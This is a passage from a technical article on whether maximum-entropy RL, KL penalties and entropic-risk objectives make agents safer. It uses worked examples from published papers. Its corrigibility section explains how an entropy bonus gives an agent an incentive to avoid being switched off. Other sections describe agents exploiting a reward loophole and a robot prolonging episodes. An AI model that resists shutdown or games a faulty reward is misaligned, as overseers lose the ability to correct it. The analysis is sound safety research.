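*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a rule that adjusts the exponent automatically for each starting solution, since a fixed value could make training unstable early on and too weak later. The rule picks the value at which the exponential weights on the sampled solutions have a KL divergence of log 2 from equal weights. Ignoring half of the samples and weighting the rest equally would give the same divergence.

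Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and about $500 of computing per problem to improve the best known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. They also produced a program for one type of graphics processor that ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. These results come from the whole method, which also restarts its search from promising earlier solutions. Seeking high rewards too strongly can narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026), which builds on the same objective, warns that a larger exponent may reduce exploration of ideas that score poorly at first but could lead to better ones.

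### Training that is cautious about the reward model

Risk aversion is more useful when the reward model might be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their scores from the average score, while keeping a KL penalty. Suppose two responses both have an average score of 2, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for one and 3 for the other. If the original model gives them equally often, a KL penalty alone leaves them equally likely. With α = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation, the tuned model gives the response with the smaller standard deviation in 81% of the cases where it gives one of the two.

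Zhai and colleagues add an uncertainty penalty, based on disagreement between reward models, because the KL penalty does little at first to discourage a poor response that receives a high score by mistake. For one sampled response, the KL penalty is α log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)), which is zero if fine-tuning has not yet changed the response's probability and negative if the probability has fallen. It grows only as the response becomes more likely, whereas the uncertainty penalty can lower the score from the first sample. They report that adding it reduced over-optimisation in summarising forum posts and answering questions.

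The method depends on the reward models making different mistakes. Zhai and colleagues found that starting the models from different random values was not enough, so they added a training term that makes them differ more. If all the models overrate the same bad response, the standard deviation of their scores is small, and the penalty does little to discourage that response.

A designer could also use CVaR, but its effect depends on which outcomes it averages. Suppose nine reward models score a response 2 and a tenth scores it −8. The average is 1, but CVaR over the worst tenth of the models is −8, so the tuned model would avoid the response. CVaR over the worst tenth of a language model's responses, all scored by a single reward model, would improve the responses with the lowest scores but would not correct a bad response that the reward model scores highly.

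## Which safety claims rest on confusing the two?

Only a risk-averse objective is cautious in the sense that matters here, but some safety claims rest on the belief that MaxEnt RL is too, and others on the belief that every exponential objective is. The published versions usually include qualifications, and people make the mistake when they drop them.

### Is a maximum-entropy policy cautious?

The closest published statement is from Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), who conclude in *Viability of Future Actions* that "entropy regularization leads to robustly safe policies". They call a policy robustly safe if it avoids a set of failure states even when noise disturbs its actions.

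A broader reading is that a MaxEnt policy avoids catastrophes simply because it maximises entropy. That would require catastrophic actions to have negligible probability, and the objective doesn't ensure this. Suppose every step offers nine equally good actions and one catastrophic action whose Q-value is 10 lower. The chance of the catastrophic action at each step is

exp(−10/α) / (9 + exp(−10/α))

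which is never zero and adds up over a long run.

| Temperature α | Chance of catastrophe per step | Chance over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00000002% | about 1 in 4 million |
| 1 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 53% |
| 5 | 1.5% | over 99.99% |

An agent that maximises expected return would never take the catastrophic action, and neither would an entropic-risk agent if the outcomes are certain. A designer can make the MaxEnt agent safer by penalising the catastrophe more, but the gap in Q-values has to double whenever the temperature doubles. (The table keeps the gap at 10. If a catastrophe ends the episode, the agent also loses its future entropy bonus, which widens the gap.)

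Massiani and colleagues rely on such a penalty. They prove that a large enough penalty makes every action that leads to unavoidable failure as improbable as the designer likes, though not impossible. They also prove that a large enough penalty makes the *mode* of the policy safe. The mode is the deterministic policy that always takes the most probable action. In the example with ten actions, the mode would never choose the catastrophe.

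Massiani and colleagues' argument for robustness works like the earlier ledge example. On a grid with a cliff, a square beside the edge has three safe moves and a square in the open has four, so the entropy bonus pushes the agent away from the edge. They leave a formal proof of robustness to future work and support the idea with experiments. They trained agents without noise, then tested the mode of each learned policy with random disturbances to its actions, over 100 episodes for each temperature.

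In one task, the agent earned more reward for leaning a pendulum towards an angle at which the agent could not hold the pendulum up. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. A one-legged hopping robot also became more robust as the temperature rose, but it hopped more slowly, and training sometimes produced a robot that stood still.

These results support the narrower claim that, with a sufficient failure penalty, the mode of a MaxEnt policy avoids failure, and a higher temperature can give it a wider margin. The penalty has to be large enough for the temperature, since Massiani and colleagues warn that "any fixed penalty is eventually overcome by high temperatures". Their theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover gambles. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 and a gamble with a mean of 1.01 and a 2% chance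 of losing 1,000, the mode is always the gamble.

*The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), a paper on automated theorem proving, makes a milder claim when it describes the entropy term as "discouraging overconfidence". This is true if overconfidence means putting nearly all the probability on one action, but the term does not make the agent less certain about the consequences of its actions. A MaxEnt agent with exact reward estimates still randomises, and one that badly overestimates an action's reward still favours that action.

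Researchers who need to limit harm can add a constraint separate from the entropy term. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) uses entropy to improve exploration and robustness, and represents safety with a constraint that keeps the expected discounted cost below a chosen level. This constraint limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still, on rare occasions, incur a very large cost.

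### Does reward robustness cover misspecified rewards?

Eysenbach and Levine write that MaxEnt RL is "robust to some degree of misspecification in the reward function" and suggest that their result may be useful when a reward is learned or misspecified. The guarantee applies only if the true reward lies inside the robust set.

The normalised set excludes many realistic errors. As the earlier bandit example showed, without an extra budget it excludes a true reward that is lower than the designer's for some actions and higher for none, as happens when the designer forgets a cost. In a one-step problem, Jensen's inequality implies that the set also excludes any true reward whose average over all actions is below that of the designer's reward, whatever the temperature.

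Suppose an agent has nine legitimate actions worth 1 and one loophole that the designer's reward function scores at 10 but whose true value is 0. Covering this error requires extra budget, which lowers the guaranteed return.

| | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of using the loophole | 99.9% | 21% |
| Budget needed to cover the error | 7.70 | 1.59 |
| Guaranteed return with that budget | 0.001 | 0.78 |
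| Actual return under the true reward | 0.001 | 0.79 |

An agent that picked actions at random would earn 0.9. The MaxEnt agent does worse at both temperatures because it still chooses the loophole more often than chance. A higher temperature helps only by reducing the faulty reward's influence on the agent's choices.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that, with state entropy, the set comes to include any reward function whose average shortfall is at most ε as the temperature grows without limit. They expect something similar for policy entropy. In the loophole example, the average shortfall is 1, so even in this limit the set includes the error only if the budget ε is at least 1.

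One of the worked examples from Eysenbach and Levine involves a more ordinary error. An agent chooses a number between −10 and 10 and pays a penalty equal to its squared distance from a target. The adversary moves the target but also halves the weight of the penalty. Halving the weight raises the reward for most actions, which makes room for the harmful change. With α = 1, the normalised set then includes a shift of 1 without any extra budget. (The paper's condition adds log 20, the logarithm of the width of the action range, where the normalised form subtracts it.)

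The result is very different if the designer gets the weight right but puts the target at 0 instead of 1. Covering that error takes a budget of 17.3, and the theorem then guarantees a return of at least −19.7. The MaxEnt policy actually earns −1.5, so the error does little harm, but the theorem does not explain why. An ordinary agent that always chose 0 would earn −1.

MaxEnt RL does protect against reward errors that overvalue some actions and undervalue others by enough to compensate. To use this guarantee, a designer should write down a plausible true reward and calculate the budget it needs.

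### Is an exponential objective conservative?

An exponential objective is conservative only when the risk parameter θ is negative. The abstract by Noorani and colleagues omits this condition and credits "exponential criteria" in general with robustness to changes in the model and environment, although the paper itself distinguishes between negative and positive θ.

Their bounds show how much the sign matters. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, the certainty equivalent of the policy is 9, and the test environment differs from training by at most 0.5 nats. With θ = −1, the chance of a return of 5 or less is at most

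(10 − 9 + 0.5) / (10 − 5) = 30%

With θ = +1 and the same certainty equivalent, the bound applies to the chance of a return of 5 or *more*. That bound is 190%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

The same mistake can make MaxEnt RL look conservative, because its values sometimes match those of an exponential objective. In the exact matches described earlier, θ is positive, so the certainty equivalent is risk-seeking.

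Copying a parameter from a formula for costs into one for rewards can also make a risk-averse agent risk-seeking. With θ = 1 instead of −1, an agent prefers a coin flip between rewards of 3 and −1 to a certain reward of 2.

Even with the correct sign, the objective penalizes only chance variation in reward. In the loophole example, a risk-averse agent would use the loophole every time, because the faulty reward function assigns it a guaranteed reward of 10.

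### Does entropy regularisation make an agent easier to stop?

A MaxEnt RL agent that is switched off loses its future entropy bonus as well as its future reward. The formulas therefore don't show that an entropy bonus makes an agent easier to switch off, even though the agent pursues reward less single-mindedly. That conclusion would follow if the agent lost only reward.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps left, each with ten equally good actions, and α is 0.1. By staying on, it can collect

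100 × 0.1 × log 10 = 23

units of entropy bonus. An off state offers only one action, doing nothing, so its entropy is zero and the agent forfeits all 23 units. If one of ten actions now switches the agent off and the rest lead to those 100 steps, the agent switches itself off less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries, even if no action ever earns a reward. As in the earlier example with eight buttons, changing α makes no difference.

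A KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy gives no such bonus, as the two-room example showed, so the agent would switch itself off 10% of the time here. But the penalty does not remove the ordinary reason to stay on. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an AI has an incentive to ignore, avoid or sabotage a shutdown request if it cannot achieve its goals once it is off. An AI that does not resist such correction is called *corrigible*.

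The paper notes that goals which look at most one step ahead are often corrigible, though agents with such goals usually perform worse. The same limit would shrink the entropy incentive. An agent that counted only one future step would lose at most 0.23 units of bonus by switching off, instead of 23.

The entropy bonus has kept agents from finishing in experiments on ordinary control tasks. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) trained soft actor-critic on a chain of five positions. The agent lost 0.05 per step, and the episode ended only when it reached the last position. With α = 0.2, acting at random earned an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gained about 0.09 for each step it kept going. When α stayed fixed, the agent made almost no progress towards the last position. When the algorithm could lower α during training, the agent eventually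 learned to finish, but more slowly.

The researchers found similar behaviour in a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for walking forward and lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. At one stage of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there, which kept it from falling and let it collect the entropy bonus until the time limit. By the time they examined this behaviour, the bonus had become very small, but the robot was still doing this. Neither task involved a person trying to switch the agent off, so the evidence concerns the incentive to prolong an episode, not deliberate resistance to being switched off.

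The entropy bonus can also encourage an agent to end an episode too early. Yu and colleagues note that this may happen with continuous actions, because entropy is negative when the policy concentrates on a narrow enough range. Whether the bonus favors longer or shorter episodes can depend on the units used to measure actions. If an action ranges from −1 to 1, a uniform policy collects a total bonus of 6.9 over 100 steps at α = 0.1. In units ten times as large, the same action ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and the total is −16.1, so the agent gains by stopping.

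Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One subtracts a running average from the entropy bonus so that it averages zero. The other leaves entropy out of the value estimates and uses it only when updating the policy, so the agent still randomises but does not seek out future entropy. With either remedy, the agent solved the chain task and did better than standard soft actor-critic on the walking task.

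A suitable reference policy can make an agent more likely to stop when asked, but the effect is limited. Suppose the reference obeys a stop request 99% of the time and carrying on earns one more unit of reward than stopping. A KL-regularised agent obeys 97% of the time at α = 1, but only 0.4% of the time at α = 0.1.

Discussions of corrigibility sometimes use "entropy" for something else. The forum post *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* proposes measuring how many futures an agent can reach and compares this number to entropy. It rates a second agent as most corrigible if adding it to the world leaves the first agent's reachable futures unchanged. If the first agent is a human user, the measure concerns the user's options, whereas the entropy bonus in MaxEnt RL concerns the AI's own. An AI with the goal of keeping its own options open has a reason to avoid being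 switched off.

### Which terms blur the line?

In *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use the phrase "risk-sensitive entropy regularization" for part of the training objective in methods that learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. They split each target distribution into its mean and the remaining shape. Training fits the mean and also minimises a cross-entropy, which measures how poorly the learned distribution predicts the remaining shape. They call this second part risk-sensitive because it uses more information than the mean. It is not a combination of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and entropic risk, although the phrase seems to name one.

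Sun and colleagues state that the resulting policy is still risk-neutral in the usual sense, since it picks the action with the highest mean return. They also describe a version that encourages exploration by adding an increasing function of the cross-entropy to the agent's value estimates. This version could favour risk, because if the learned distribution already matches the target shape, doubling the spread of both raises the cross-entropy by log 2 and so increases the bonus.

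"Soft-robust" is another misleading name. In MaxEnt RL, "soft" refers to the log-sum-exp over actions. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) uses "soft-robust" for methods that are cautious about which model of the environment is correct, without always planning for the worst one. The paper applies the entropic risk measure to this uncertainty and distinguishes its approach from risk aversion about random transitions. The method does involve risk aversion, but nothing about it carries over to MaxEnt RL.

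"Robust" also has several meanings. Eysenbach and Levine use it for a return that stays high when the rewards or dynamics change, while Massiani and colleagues use it for avoiding failure when the actions are noisier. An agent can keep a high average return and still fail more often, or avoid failure by standing still and earning little.

### Do stochastic policies still make agents safer?

Maximum-entropy methods can improve safety when the danger is that the environment will change in a way that defeats a single fixed plan. The earlier experiments with blocked routes and displaced objects showed benefits, and a designer does not have to accept every side effect to get them. In a large set of control tasks, Yu and colleagues found that using entropy only in the policy update gave comparable or better performance and robustness than also using it in the value estimates. Much of the benefit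 may therefore come from training with varied actions rather than from valuing future entropy.

The agents in the experiments by Massiani and colleagues kept away from danger because they valued states where many safe actions remained. The same preference makes an agent avoid an off state, which has only one action. If a designer leaves entropy out of the value estimates to make the agent easier to stop, the agent may also keep less distance from a cliff.

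One way to keep the margin is to give the off state a reward equal to the entropy bonus the agent loses by being switched off, which was 23 units in the earlier example. The right amount depends on the temperature, the number of actions and the time left. If the reward is too large, the agent has an incentive to switch itself off.

### Three checks for a safety claim

A reader can test most claims of this kind on a small problem with exact values, where learning errors cannot confuse the result.

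One way to test a supposedly cautious agent is to widen a payoff around its mean, replacing a final reward of 1 with a coin flip between 3 and −1, then between 21 and −19. The payoff must come after the agent's last decision, so that the agent cannot respond to the result. A MaxEnt agent's policy should stay exactly the same. For an entropic-risk agent with θ = −1, the value of the payoff falls from 1 to −0.325 and then to −18.3. If the agent being tested does not react, its caution has nothing to do with the spread of outcomes.

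Duplicating an action without changing what it does makes a MaxEnt agent choose that action more often, as earlier examples showed. Merging duplicates has the opposite effect. In a version of the example from Zhang and colleagues, the good and bad states have ten actions each. One action in the good state earns 1 and the other nine earn −20, while all ten actions in the bad state earn −1. At α = 1, the agent goes to the bad state about 57% of the time. Merging the ten identical actions there into one lowers this to 12%.

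The cliff example also fails this check. If each safe move beside the edge is duplicated, a square there has six safe actions, compared with four in the open, so the entropy bonus pulls the agent towards the cliff.

| Objective | Widening a payoff | Duplicating an action |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | no effect | no effect |
| MaxEnt RL | no effect | the agent chooses that action more often |
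| KL-regularised RL | no effect | no effect if the copies share the original's reference probability |
| Entropic risk, θ < 0 | the agent values the payoff less | no effect |
| Entropic risk, θ > 0 | the agent values the payoff more | no effect |

The final check is what the exponential is averaged over. In a formula, this is what the sum or expectation runs over, and in a program, it is the set of samples the code exponentiates before averaging. An average over the agent's possible actions describes how the agent chooses. An average over possible next states or returns describes an attitude to chance, and one over candidate models, as in the work by Russel and colleagues, describes an attitude to the designer's own uncertainty. An average over whole trajectories mixes the agent's choices with chance, so the next check is whether the environment is deterministic.
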